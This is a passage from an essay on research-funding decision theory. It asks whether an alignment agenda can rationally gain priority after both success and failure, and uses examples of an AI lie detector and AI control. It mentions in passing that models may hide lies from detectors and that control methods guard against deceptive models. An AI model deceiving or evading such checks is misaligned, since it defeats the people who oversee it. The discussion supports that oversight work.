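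The lie detector example shows how correlation affects a grant decision. We assumed earlier that a complete solution to undetected lying was worth $1 billion whether or not the method had a future. Suppose instead that it is worth $700 million if the method has a future and $1.2 billion if it doesn't, because models that are good at hiding lies both defeat the detector and do more damage. With a 40 per cent chance that the method has a future, the average value is still $1 billion.

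| | Chance that the method has a future | Average value of a solution | Good per dollar, multiplying averages | Actual expected good per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 40% | $1.0 billion | $2.50 | $1.75 |
| After a success | 60% | $0.9 billion | $3.38 | $2.63 |
| After a failure | 20% | $1.1 billion | $1.38 | $0.88 |

The failure makes the problem look 10 per cent more important, but it halves the agenda's priority, from $1.75 to about 88 cents, the same drop as if importance hadn't changed. All the extra importance comes from cases where the method doesn't work, and the grant then achieves nothing however much the problem matters. The mastermind's $1,000 prize in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* was worthless to most players for the same reason.

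A supporter could save this defence only by arguing that the failure makes the problem more important in the cases where the method still works. The chance of those cases has halved, so the problem's importance within them would have to more than double for the priority to rise. That increase is possible for some experiments, but under the rule for fixed grants, a success would then have to lower the priority.

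### When a factor is a divisor

A score can rise after both results in only one way, and only because it starts too low. Neglectedness is calculated by dividing by current spending, and a funder may divide by the average amount they expect others to spend. The proof doesn't cover this score. The geometric mean of the possible spending figures is still no higher than their average, but dividing by a smaller number gives a larger answer, so the inequality for that factor is reversed.

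Suppose importance, tractability and other people's spending all start at 1, and success and failure are equally likely. A success raises importance and tractability to 1.3 and attracts other funders, so spending rises to 1.6. A failure lowers importance and tractability to 0.7 and discourages other funders, so spending falls to 0.4. Each quantity still averages 1. The priority score is importance times tractability divided by spending, so it is 1.3 × 1.3 ÷ 1.6, or about 1.06, after a success and 0.7 × 0.7 ÷ 0.4, or about 1.23, after a failure. Both are higher than the starting score of 1.

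But a funder who expected these two outcomes should have started with the average of their scores, about 1.14. Success then lowers the score and failure raises it. Dividing by average spending understated the starting score because spending below the average raises the ratio by more than spending the same amount above it lowers the ratio. If the funder had instead averaged neglectedness across the two cases, both neglectedness and the score would have started at about 1.56, and either result would have lowered the score. The funder's choice of average before the experiment can therefore make both results seem to raise the score or both seem to lower it.

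*Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading* warns that an average of ratios and a ratio of averages may differ by orders of magnitude when an intervention has a very small chance of a huge effect. In one of its examples, on the cost-effectiveness of scientific research, the two methods gave 19 and 12. A funder can avoid the problem by calculating the good done per dollar in each possible case and then averaging the results.

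### The problem and the method

The defence is partly right, because a method's failure can raise the priority of its problem and of rival methods. If the lie detector's failure shows that undetected lying is more dangerous than expected, all work on lying by AI models becomes more important. AI control already allows for deceptive models, so the failure needn't make its methods look less tractable. Suppose control starts with an importance of 10 and a tractability of 0.2, for a score of 2. The detector's failure raises importance to 12 and control's score to 2.4, while a success would have lowered the score to 1.6. Control's score still can't rise after both results, but it rises when the detector's falls. Before the test the detector was ahead by 3 to 2, and after a failure it is behind by 1.8 to 2.4.

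The same can hold for the problem as a whole. Suppose a grant is split evenly between the lie detector and nine other methods that each have a tractability of 0.2. Average tractability is 0.21 and the score is 2.1. After the failure, average tractability falls to 0.195 but importance rises to 12, so the score rises to 2.34. After a success, the score would have fallen to 1.8. "This failure shows how much the problem matters" can therefore be a good argument for spending more on the problem even when it is a bad argument for spending more on the lie detector.

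In *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a set of notes on rough calculations using importance, tractability and neglectedness, Lizka observes that people often apply the framework to approaches, such as AI alignment, when it was meant for problems. An approach may solve only a small part of a problem even with unlimited money, and it may be "a total dud". People also tend to take importance from a broad problem and neglectedness from a narrow kind of work. A supporter of the failed detector does this if they cite the danger of all AI deception and then point out how few people build lie detectors.

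Lizka also shows how redefining a problem can raise its score. Someone adds a group of neglected and nearly hopeless problems to the original one, making it 1,000 times as important, then applies the common rule of thumb that tractability rarely differs by more than a factor of 100 between problems. The score rises at least tenfold, though the money would go to the same work as before. If a supporter redefines the problem only after a failure, the score can rise after both success and failure, because the two scores are for different problems.

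One method's failure doesn't always favour its rivals, because it may show that the problem itself is hard. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models this ambiguity. A researcher can pay to develop new approaches, each either valid or flawed, and divides their effort among them. A valid approach eventually produces a breakthrough, but more slowly if the problem is hard. Until a breakthrough comes, the researcher can't tell whether the approach is flawed or the problem is hard. The reward for a breakthrough is fixed, so the model isolates what failure shows about tractability.

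If the researcher knew the problem's difficulty, they would try one approach after another and never go back. Wu proved that when the difficulty is unknown, the best plan includes returning to abandoned approaches. In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75 per cent chance of being valid, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and valid approaches work twice as fast if the problem is easy. The researcher spends 1.06 units of time on a first approach and 1.06 on a second. If neither has worked, they divide their effort between the two until time 2.25 before starting a third.

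Returning to the first approach makes sense because the second one's failure makes the problem look harder, so the first approach's lack of results is weaker evidence that it is flawed. Under Wu's formulas, the chance that the first approach is valid rises from 41 per cent when the researcher leaves it to 43 per cent when they come back. Its expected rate of success still falls slightly, from 0.518 to 0.516 per unit of time, because even a valid approach works slowly on a hard problem. The expected rate for a new approach falls much further, from 1.05 to 0.98, and thinking up a new approach also takes effort. So the old approach has become a better choice relative to a new one, although its own prospects are slightly worse. A funder who looks only at rankings could mistake this for a rise in the old approach's priority.

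Whether the detector's failure raises control's priority therefore depends on how much difficulty the two agendas share. With importance up from 10 to 12, control's score rises only if its tractability falls by less than a sixth, staying above about 0.167. If the detector failed because lies leave no readable trace in a model's internal activity, other methods that look for such a trace will probably lose more than a sixth of their tractability. Control methods that check a model's actions without reading its internals may lose almost none.

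## When can either result make further work worth more?

A grant that pays for the same work whatever the result can't gain value from both success and failure. But research teams can usually look at a result before they decide what to do next. Suppose the lie-detector team knows that lies leave a trace either early or late in a model's processing, and it can afford to build a detector for only one of these stages. The detector would do $10 million of good if it checks the right stage, and none otherwise. The team thinks the two stages are equally likely, so either choice is worth $5 million on average.

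The team can first try a cheap version of the early detector on a small model. This trial succeeds 80 per cent of the time if the trace is early and fails 80 per cent of the time if the trace is late. The early detector is worth $8 million after a success, and the late detector is worth the same after a failure. Further work is therefore worth $8 million after either result, up from $5 million before the trial.

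The rule for fixed grants still holds. The early detector's value goes from $5 million to either $8 million or $2 million, which average to $5 million, and the same is true of the late one. The team gains because it can now choose between the detectors after seeing the result.

### Good's theorem

In a 1967 note, the statistician I. J. Good proved the general result that deciding after seeing free information is, on average, at least as good as deciding without it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the note to a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. Someone betting on a horse can work out its chances from the jockey alone, or from the jockey and much else. On one theory of probability, both answers are correct relative to their evidence, so Ayer asked why the bettor should prefer the second. Good answered that people who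 use more evidence can expect to make better decisions.

A small table is enough for the proof. Each entry for a detector is the probability of a trial result multiplied by the detector's value after that result, in millions of dollars.

| | Trial succeeds | Trial fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early detector | 0.5 × 8 = 4 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 5 |
| Late detector | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 0.5 × 8 = 4 | 5 |
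| Better detector in each case | 4 | 4 | 8 |

A team that decides before the trial has to pick one row and accept its total. A team that decides afterwards can take the highest entry in each column. No row can do better than that, because none of its entries is higher than the highest in the same column. In symbols, if *f*(*j*, *k*) is the entry for project *j* and result *k*, then

sum over *k* of [max over *j* of *f*(*j*, *k*)] ≥ max over *j* of [sum over *k* of *f*(*j*, *k*)].

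The two sides are equal only if one project is at least as good as every other after every result. The difference between them, here $3 million, is the value of information, which is how much better we expect a decision to turn out if we know the result when we make it.

Others had reached versions of the theorem before Good. Torsell describes an argument that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published in 1931. In 1986 the philosopher Brian Skyrms found another version in two pages of notes by Frank Ramsey, who had died in 1930.

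### How undecided the team has to be

Good's theorem is about the average over results, so it doesn't guarantee that every result will make further work more valuable. Every result did in the example because the team had no idea which detector to build. The next table keeps the same trial but changes the team's starting opinion. Values are again in millions of dollars.

| Chance that the trace is early | Best project before the trial | After a success | After a failure | Average after the trial |
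|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 60% | 6 | 8.6 | 7.3 | 8 |
| 70% | 7 | 9.0 | 6.3 | 8 |
| 90% | 9 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 9 |

Further work gains value after both results only if the team starts out less than two-thirds sure of either detector. If the team is 70 per cent sure of the early detector, the trial is still useful because a failure would make it switch to the late one, but the expected value of further work would then be lower than before the trial. If it is 90 per cent sure, it would build the early detector even after a failure, so the trial can't change that choice.

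The alternative also has to be good enough for a failure to make further work worth more. Suppose the late detector would do only $3 million of good even if the trace is late. The team starts with the early detector, worth $5 million. After a failure, the late detector is worth $2.4 million and the early one $2 million, so the value of further work has fallen from $5 million to $2.4 million. Supporters who say that a failure has shown them what to do next therefore need to have in mind a particular project that is now worth more than their best project was before the failure.

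### The rise was foreseeable

Even when both results raise the value of further work, the funder could have predicted the rise. Before the trial, a grant covering both the trial and the follow-up was already worth $8 million, less the trial's cost. The $5 million figure was the value of a worse plan, skipping the trial and guessing.

Suppose the trial costs $1 million and either detector costs $4 million. Building one without a trial does $1.25 of good per dollar. The full plan does $8 million of good for $5 million, or $1.60 per dollar. Once the trial is over, the funder can get the same $8 million for another $4 million, or $2 per dollar. The priority of the next grant therefore rises from $1.60 to $2 after either result, but only because someone has already paid for the trial. The team learns from the result which detector to build, but the funder has no reason to value the full plan more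 highly than before.

This matters most when the funder's bar lies between the two figures. Suppose the money could do $1.80 of good per dollar elsewhere, so the bar is $1.80. The full plan falls short, but if the team gets a separate grant for the trial, the follow-up will clear the bar whatever the trial shows. A funder who looks at one stage at a time can therefore end up funding a plan they would have rejected as a whole. They should judge the first grant together with the follow-up it makes possible. Spending $4 million on the follow-up would do $0.8 million more good than spending it elsewhere, which is less than the $1.8 million of good that the trial's $1 million would have done elsewhere.

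If another organisation has paid for the trial, the funder can properly start from the $2 figure. After either result, the agenda then deserves a grant that it didn't deserve before. The reason is that someone else paid for the trial, and the funder already had that reason when the other organisation announced the trial.

### What Good's theorem takes for granted

Free information can do harm if collecting it spoils the thing being studied. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* illustrates this with a scene from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry until it is needed. When Abbott asks whether he is sure it is dry, Costello says yes, because he lit it earlier to check. An alignment team can make a similar mistake by publishing its only set of test questions, since later models may then be trained on them.

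People must also expect to use the information sensibly. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a worm in the brain to make them believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows, and a compulsive loser who understands the result but then picks the worst option. Neither should expect to gain from an experiment. A funder who tends to overreact to weak evidence has a milder version of the same problem.

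Acquiring information can also leave people worse off because of how others react to it. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), London and Mohseni credit the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing this in 1971. For example, a published failure might drive away an agenda's other funders even if it has shown the team a better project.

### When the work changes the world

Research can also help an agenda through its effects on the world. An experiment may leave behind software, data and trained people, which can make the next grant more valuable whatever the result.

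In the original lie-detector test, the agenda's priority rose from $2.50 of good per dollar to $3.75 after a success and fell to $1.25 after a failure. Suppose the team also writes software for the test, and this software triples the good done by each later dollar. The priority is then $11.25 after a success and $3.75 after a failure, both above $2.50. A supporter can honestly say that the agenda deserves higher priority than before, whichever result the test gave.

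The failure itself is still bad news, though, as it is when other funders pull out. The priority rises because of the software, and only if the software's benefit outweighs the bad news. If the software only doubled the work that the same money could do, a failure would leave the priority at $2.50, where it started.

The same arithmetic applies if the danger grows while the team is working. If more powerful models triple the harm that undetected lying could do, the priority again ends at $11.25 or $3.75. But the danger would have grown whether or not anyone ran the test, and it makes rival methods for dealing with lies more valuable too.

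Time can also make a result less useful. In *Value of Information in Dynamic Decision Making*, Shaiderman and Solan (2026) studied decision makers who must predict a changing state on a fixed date. One example is a naval unit tracking a submarine that moves every day. An extra day lets the unit search again, but it also lets the submarine move again. If the chance that the submarine is in each place is the same from day to day before any search, extra days of searching never hurt. If the unit starts with better information than that, a longer search can leave it worse off.

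The team choosing between two detectors could face the same trade-off. Suppose its trial takes a year, and there is a one in four chance that new models will have switched the trace from early to late, or from late to early, by the time it ends. A result that would have been right 80 per cent of the time is then right only 65 per cent of the time, so acting on it has an expected value of $6.5 million, which is still better than guessing. But a team that was 90 per cent sure at the start that the trace was early could have built the early detector at once, with an expected value of $9 million. If it runs the trial first, it can expect only $7 million.

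### Can an agenda climb the rankings after either result?

Supporters sometimes claim only that an agenda has moved up a funder's list. This can happen after either result, even if the agenda's own value hasn't changed. Suppose an agenda is worth 10 and two rivals are worth 11 each. An experiment will raise the value of one rival and lower the value of the other, and each rival is equally likely to gain.

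| | Agenda | First rival | Second rival | Agenda's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 10 | 11 | 11 | Third |
| After a success | 10 | 14 | 8 | Second |
| After a failure | 10 | 8 | 14 | Second |

The rivals' values still average 11, and the agenda rises from third to second after either result. A funder with money for two grants would have chosen both rivals before the experiment, for a total value of 22. Afterwards, whatever the result, the funder should choose the agenda and the stronger rival, for a total of 24.

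But the agenda can't rank first after both results unless it was already first. If it is worth more than any given rival after a success and also after a failure, its average value must be higher than that rival's. Those averages are the values before the experiment, so the agenda was already ahead of every rival. It can, however, move up to second place after both results, because it can overtake a different rival each time.

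The statistician Leonard Savage turned this kind of reasoning into a principle in 1954. Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, retells Savage's story of a businessman considering buying a property before a presidential election. The businessman decides that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win. Savage concluded that the businessman should buy without waiting to find out. In general, anyone who would prefer one act to another if they knew an event would happen, and also if they knew it wouldn't, should prefer that act when they don't know whether it will.

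The funder with two grants can leave the agenda out before the experiment and include it after either result because the principle compares whole acts, such as funding the agenda and the first rival together. That act is worth 24 after a success and 18 after a failure, so its average is 21, which is less than the 22 for funding both rivals.

The team with the two detectors is not an exception either. Suppose a rival agenda is worth $6 million. Before the trial, each detector is worth $5 million. After it, one is worth $8 million and the other $2 million, and the result determines which. Neither detector is therefore worth more than the rival after both results. The plan of running the trial and building the better detector is, but that plan was already worth $7 million before the trial, even after subtracting the trial's $1 million cost.

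An exception arises when the act changes the chance of the event. Pearl describes Richard Jeffrey's version of the story, in which the election is for mayor and the businessman expects the Democrat to be a disaster for the city. Buying the property would help the Democrat win. It is a good deal once either candidate has won, but it can be a terrible deal before the vote. Pearl therefore requires that the choice between the two acts not affect how likely the event is.

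A research grant could break this condition. Suppose an experiment is worth 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and the next grant adds 5 in either case. With even odds, a funder who never makes the grant can expect 50. If promising the grant in advance makes the team careless and cuts the chance of success to 40 per cent, the funder can expect only 45. The funder does best, with an expected 55, by making no promise, waiting for the result, and then paying whether the experiment succeeds or fails.

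### When the funder would pay anyway

If the grant can't affect the result, and the funder would pay after either one, the funder doesn't need the result to decide whether to pay. The funder with a $1 bar would have paid for the lie detector after either result, so they had nothing to gain by waiting for the test before deciding whether to fund the agenda. The result might still help the funder choose between projects or decide how much to give.

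Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, show that the size of a change in opinion has little to do with its value. Suppose someone will act only if a claim is at least 50 per cent likely. News that raises its probability from 49 to 90 per cent is valuable because it changes what they do, while news that raises it from 51 to 90 per cent is worth nothing for that decision, though it changes their opinion almost as much.

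People find Savage's principle hard to apply when their reasons depend on the result. Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, gave people good reasons to accept an option if an event happened and different reasons to accept it if it didn't. People who didn't know whether the event had happened often turned the option down, apparently because they had no single clear reason to accept. They followed the principle once they realised what they would choose in each case. According to FORRT's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, an entry in an atlas of replications, Ziano and colleagues later reproduced the result for a problem about paying to know an outcome, but not for one about choice under risk.

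Similarly, funders may be willing to fund an agenda after a success because its method looks promising, and after a failure because the team now has a better plan. If both reasons are sound, they don't need to wait for the result. If they still feel they must wait, they may doubt that they would fund it after a failure.

### Each result leaves less to learn

Supporters often justify research by what it will reveal, but the value of finding out more tends to fall as results come in. Before its trial, the team with two equally promising detectors could expect to do $5 million of good. A perfect test would have shown which one to build and raised that to $10 million, so the test was worth $5 million. After either result of the real trial, the detector that looks better has an expected value of $8 million, so a perfect test could add only $2 million.

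The $3 million fall equals the value of what the trial revealed. Frankel and Kamenica prove that, in general, the expected fall in the value of perfect information equals the expected value of the news. They call the value of perfect information the cost of uncertainty, because it is what a person loses on average by not knowing the facts. So an agenda whose only purpose is to inform a decision should, on average, lose priority as it reports results. Its supporters can't cite how much it has revealed about that decision and still expect as much to remain.

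A single surprising result can make further work worth more. If the team starts out 70 per cent sure that the trace is early, a perfect test is worth $3 million. A success in the trial lowers that to about $1 million, but a failure leaves the team less sure what to build and raises it to about $3.7 million. After such a failure, "we need to look into this further" is a good argument. It can't be a good argument after every result, because the trial still lowers the value of a perfect test on average, to $2 million.

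The value of a particular follow-up test is harder to predict than the value of a perfect one. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) proved in *All Substitution Is Local* that one source of information can make another less valuable only if the first could change the decision by itself. In one of their examples, two sources bear on the same choice between two options, and consulting the first reduces the value of the second from 2.5 to about 0.09. In another, the first source can't change the decision, but consulting it raises the value of the second by a quarter because it rules out possibilities that the second is bad at telling apart.

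The original lie-detector test is like the second example. With the funder's bar at $1 of good per dollar, one test can't change the decision, so it has no immediate value. But after a failure, a second test could change it. The detector would have a 58 per cent chance of failing again, and a second failure would lower the agenda's priority to 54 cents. The funder would then spend the money elsewhere and gain 46 cents per dollar. On average, the second test is therefore worth about 27 cents for each dollar of the planned grant. After a success, a second test would be worth nothing, because the funder would fund the agenda even if that test failed.

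The value of further testing can also rise again as models change. Suppose the team with two equally promising detectors has run its trial, so that a perfect test is worth $2 million. A year later, there is a one in four chance that the trace has moved in new models, and the old result is right only 65 per cent of the time. A perfect test is now worth $3.5 million, which gives the team a good reason to test again, whichever way the first trial came out.

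## Can a rational person ever expect to become more confident?

The proof that average confidence can't change assumes that people have listed every possible result in advance, can tell which one occurred, and respond to it as probability theory requires. Philosophers disagree about what follows when any of these assumptions fails, and some think that a rational person can then expect to become more confident. If they are right, a supporter of an alignment agenda might be entitled to expect every experiment to increase their confidence in it.

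### A gauge checked against itself

*Tell Me You Love Me* (Titelbaum, 2010) discusses Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, a driver who has no idea whether her car's fuel gauge works. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge is right this time. She reasons the same way when it reads "half". After counting many readings as correct, she concludes that the gauge is reliable, though she has never checked the tank any other way.

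An alignment team would be reasoning like Roxanne if it counted a statement as a lie whenever its lie detector flagged it, and then reported that the detector had caught every lie.

Titelbaum calls this a no-lose investigation and defines it by three conditions. At the start, the person has no justification for believing the claim. They know that nothing they learn will justify rejecting it. And they know that if the claim is true, they will end up with justification for believing it. Titelbaum argues that a correct theory of justification can't allow such investigations. His argument counts against the theory that a belief is justified whenever a reliable process produces it, since on that theory Roxanne succeeds if her gauge happens to work.

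In another of Titelbaum's examples, a king hears a rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests if the rumour is right, and to invent convincing ones if it is wrong. The stories the king hears that evening are all true, but he learns nothing about the rumour from them, because he would have heard similar stories either way.

This seems to conflict with Demski's point that a test can support a claim even if it could not have refuted it. The two are compatible once we consider whether the person would notice that support was missing. Suppose the king could always tell when he had no good reason to believe the rumour. He knows that a true rumour would give him one, so if he found none, he could conclude that the rumour was false. The evening could therefore have refuted the rumour. That possibility could be ruled out only if it were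 certain that he would have good reason to believe the rumour tomorrow, and then he would already have good reason today.

Titelbaum sets aside people who will forget something relevant or lose the ability to reason about it. Demski's dreamer belongs in this group, because a sleeping person can't notice that they have failed to check whether they are awake, whereas a funder waiting for a team's result can notice that it hasn't arrived.

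### Ordering good news

People often try to collect evidence for what they would like to believe. Salow (2018) argues in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* that this can't work for people who reason properly and remember what they are doing. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that someone who wanted to believe in God could do so by reading books by believers and avoiding books by atheists. But a reader who remembers choosing the books that way has to take it into account, and that changes what they can learn from the books.

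Salow compares them to jurors who have heard only the prosecution. The jurors knew that the prosecutor would present only incriminating facts, so a case about as strong as they expected should not make them more confident of guilt, even if it sounds strong. A weaker case than they expected should make them less confident.

A funder who asks a friend of the research team to review a method is in the same position. If the friend would praise 95 per cent of good methods and 90 per cent of bad ones, praise should raise the funder's confidence that the method is good from 40 to only 41 per cent, while a lukewarm review should lower it to 25 per cent.

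Choosing when to stop collecting evidence doesn't help either. Salow imagines someone who knows that a coin is either fair or biased towards heads, and who keeps tossing it until heads are ahead. They will end up with more heads than tails, but that doesn't always favour bias. If the biased coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, one head from one toss favours bias by 1.2 to 1, but 50 heads and 49 tails favour fairness by about 6 to 1. Similarly, a team that keeps running experiments until its successes outnumber its failures can guarantee that it has a favourable result to report, but a funder who sees the full record needn't be misled.

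A person could predictably become more confident that they are popular by asking a friend to tell them so in a year's time and then forgetting the request. Salow excludes this case because it relies on losing information. Institutions can lose information too. A foundation might commission a friendly review, and staff who join later might take it for an independent one. Their increased confidence could be reasonable given what they know, but whoever planned this would have misled them.

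### When people can't tell what they have learned

Salow found that the ban on biased inquiry depends on an assumption he calls the access principle, which is that people can always tell from their evidence what evidence they have and what they lack. Many philosophers reject it. They say that someone who sees a red wall in good light learns that it is red, while someone who sees a white wall under a red lamp learns only that it looks red and can't tell that they have learned less.

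If that is right, people can exploit it. Suppose someone is 50 per cent confident that they are popular. They ask a friend who knows the truth to paint a white wall red if they are popular, and to shine a red light on it if they aren't. If they are popular, they see a red wall and become certain that they are popular. If they aren't, they learn nothing and stay at 50 per cent. So before looking, their expected confidence is 75 per cent, and there is no chance that it will fall below 50.

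Salow builds a second scheme from a clock with no markings. The friend sets its only hand to 53 minutes if the person is popular, and otherwise tosses a coin to choose between 52 and 54. The person can distinguish positions two minutes apart, but not one minute apart. If the hand is at 53, they can't rule out any of the three positions, so their confidence that they are popular stays at 50 per cent. If it is at 52, they can rule out only 54, which raises their confidence to 67 per cent. If it is at 54, they can rule out only 52, and their confidence rises by the same amount. So this scheme raises a person's confidence that they are popular only if they are unpopular. Anyone who used both the wall and the clock would be certain to gain evidence of their popularity.

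Salow considers this absurd and concludes that the stories describe the evidence wrongly. In the clock case, people may really be relying on their best guess about the hand's position. Someone whose best guess is 51 has strong evidence that the hand isn't at 53, so looking at the clock can bring bad news. Salow also proved that, in an idealised model of probability, biased inquiry is possible if and only if the access principle fails.

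Gallow (2018), in *Updating for Externalists*, agrees that such schemes can't be rational but blames the usual method of updating. His example is a game in which Bonnie hides a ball under one of three cups. A player guesses the second cup, and Bonnie then lifts an empty one from the other two. If the player learns only that this cup is empty, ordinary updating raises their confidence in the second cup from a third to a half, whichever cup Bonnie lifts. If a friend places the ball under the second cup only when the player is popular, the player can become as confident of their popularity as they like by repeating the game. Their confidence rises from a half to two-thirds, then four-fifths, then eight-ninths.

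The usual answer is that the player also learns that Bonnie chose to lift that cup. Since she was always going to reveal an empty one, the player's confidence in the second cup should stay at a third. Gallow wanted a rule for people who may not be able to tell exactly what they have learned, or whether they have responded to it correctly. Under his rule, they treat their response as a fallible sign of what they experienced. They average the opinions that each possible experience would support, weighting each by how likely that experience is given their response.

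Suppose a clock hand is equally likely to be in any of four positions. A person has an 80 per cent chance of responding to the correct position and a 10 per cent chance of responding to each of its neighbours. If they respond as though the hand were at position 2, Gallow's rule makes them 80 per cent confident in position 2 and 10 per cent confident in each of positions 1 and 3. He proved that this rule leaves a person's confidence unchanged on average. It also gives the highest expected accuracy of any rule such a fallible person could follow.

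Supporters of an agenda can play Bonnie's game without noticing. Suppose exactly one of three methods will scale, and a supporter of the second asks an engineer who knows the answer to name one of the other two that won't scale. The engineer can always do so. The second method's chances are still a third, though the supporter may feel they have risen to a half.

An appraiser can't easily claim that the access principle fails for an experiment's main result. If the team has defined success in advance and publishes its score, the appraiser can tell whether the experiment succeeded. The principle is more likely to fail for impressions, such as whether a model's written reasoning seemed honest. Even then, both Salow and Gallow reject a plan to become more confident whatever happens.

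### Dorst's case for predictable drift

In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) accepts the conclusion that Salow and Gallow reject. He argues that rational people can expect their opinions to move in a particular direction when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that they should be unsure how to respond to it.

His main example is a word puzzle. Haley has seven seconds to decide whether a string such as "P_A_ET" can be completed to make a word. The string can be completed if and only if a fair coin landed heads. If she finds "planet", she knows she should be certain of heads, but if she finds nothing, she may wonder whether she has missed something obvious.

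Suppose Haley finds half of the hidden words. On the ordinary account, finding nothing should always lower her confidence in heads from 50 to 33 per cent. Dorst thinks that a string with a hidden word may look more like a word than a string without one, and that a rational person would respond to this even though they can't be sure they have noticed it. In his model, Haley should therefore be 67 per cent confident in heads when there is a word she has missed.

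| What happens | Chance | Ordinary confidence in heads | Confidence in Dorst's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no word | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Haley misses the word | 25% | 33% | 67% |
| Haley finds the word | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | 50% | 58% |

Haley's average confidence rises by 8 points, yet in every row Dorst's figure is at least as close to the truth as the ordinary one. Dorst counts a change of opinion as rational if the person would expect it to improve their decisions, which is the benefit of free information in Good's theorem. He proved that this standard rules out expected drift in confidence when evidence is unambiguous, but not when it is ambiguous.

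Dorst tested whether people drift this way. One group saw puzzles that they could complete only if a coin had landed heads, and the other saw puzzles that they could complete only if it had landed tails. Average confidence in heads ended at 57.7 per cent in the first group and 36.3 per cent in the second. Two other groups got their evidence by drawing marbles from urns, where a draw could be weak evidence but its meaning was clear. These groups moved apart much less. This suggests that ambiguity contributes to the drift, but it doesn't show that the people who drifted were rational.

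Large, confident predictions of drift are harder to defend. If Haley is 90 per cent sure that she will end up at least 90 per cent confident of something, she must already be at least 81 per cent confident, or she would expect her final opinion to be worse than her present one. Dorst avoids this limit by requiring Haley to expect improvement only on the questions she cares about, such as how the coins landed, and by allowing her to forget the letters she saw. A long series of puzzles can then take her from 50 per cent confidence to near certainty that most of the coins landed heads. She can foresee this at the start, even though she expects each puzzle to make her more accurate when she comes to it.

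*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, an essay defending the ordinary account, objects that Dorst never says clearly what Haley observes. In his model, a string looks like a word exactly when a word exists, so looking like a word can't be a separate clue. If she has some feeling that the string looks like a word, she can estimate beforehand how often she would have it with and without a word. Ordinary updating then applies and the drift disappears. The essay accepts that people may drift in practice, because nobody can keep track of all these probabilities, but treats the drift as a mistake.

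A reader's comment on the essay uses bets to try to show the mistake. The reader would buy a ticket from Haley that pays $1 if the coin landed heads, and agree now on a price for a tails ticket, based on what she expects to think it is worth later. Together the tickets would cost less than the $1 they are certain to pay. Haley can refuse this deal, because the tails ticket is worth 50 cents to her now. But she might instead sell the heads ticket for 50 cents now and the tails ticket later, at whatever she then thinks it is worth. In Dorst's model she then gains 17 cents if there is no word, loses 17 cents if she misses one, and loses 50 cents if she finds one. Dorst proved that she avoids a certain loss, but she loses about 8 cents on average. That is an awkward result for a rational person, though it doesn't settle whether people as limited as Haley could do better.

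Even if Dorst is right, his model doesn't let an appraiser plan to read both results favourably. When Haley finds nothing, her confidence falls on average from 50 to 44 per cent. It rises only in the cases where she has missed a word, and she can't tell which those are. If she raised her confidence to 67 per cent after every unsuccessful search, she would be far too confident, because there is a word to find in only a third of those searches.

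Dorst's argument suggests a more charitable view of supporters who gradually become more confident. He thinks people's existing beliefs can make it easier for them to recognise flaws in arguments against their side. If so, a supporter who examines every experiment honestly may still find more of the real flaws in the experiments that failed than in those that succeeded, and so grow more confident.

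Two people can move further apart after seeing the same evidence without either violating conservation of expected evidence. If they disagree about whether a reviewer is honest, for example, the reviewer's praise may raise one person's confidence in an agenda and lower the other's. Criticism from the same reviewer would then have to lower the first person's confidence and raise the second's. *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) attributes much of the conflict in this literature to different definitions of polarisation.

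### When the list of possibilities changes

In research, the ordinary assumptions often fail for simpler reasons. Estimates before and after an experiment must be about the same claim, and some claims change their meaning while their wording stays the same. "The detector works on the newest models" is about different models in January and December. A supporter may be 40 per cent confident of it in January and 60 per cent confident in December, after a failed experiment, because the newer models are easier to read. This can happen even if the failure was not evidence for the claim.

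New hypotheses are a more serious exception, because Salow's proof assumes that nobody discovers a possibility they hadn't considered. Suppose a team thinks its lie detector picks up either a general sign of lying or nothing useful. The detector fails, but the pattern of errors suggests that models represent lies about themselves differently from lies about the world. Nobody had thought of this, and it points to a small change that might make the method work. The funder's confidence in the method, broadly defined, could reasonably rise after the failure. The old probabilities don't rule this out, because the hypotheses they covered didn't include what turned out to be the best explanation.

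But the funder can't plan on it, because nobody can describe the new hypothesis before the test or say whether it will favour the agenda. A success can also suggest an unwelcome hypothesis, such as that the detector was responding to a statement's topic rather than its truth.

A funder who has learned from experience that failures often lead to helpful ideas should include this in their estimate beforehand. In the lie-detector example, the funder's average confidence after a failure has to be 20 per cent. If one failure in four suggests an idea that takes their confidence to 50 per cent, the other three must take it to 10 per cent. A funder or team that expects to learn from failures should therefore be more discouraged by a failure that suggests no helpful ideas.

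### When someone hasn't finished thinking

The rule also assumes that people have already worked out everything that follows from what they know. Nobody has, so an experiment sometimes prompts a supporter to notice an argument that was already available. Suppose the funder is 40 per cent confident in the lie detector, and that while the test is running, an analyst finds a proof that lies must leave some trace in a model. The proof alone would raise the funder's confidence to 70 per cent. With the test result as well, their confidence would be 84 per cent after a success and 47 per cent after a failure.

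Both figures are above 40 because of the proof, which the analyst could have found without the test. Someone who suspects that more thought would strengthen the case for an agenda should do that thinking first, then judge the experiment against their updated confidence.

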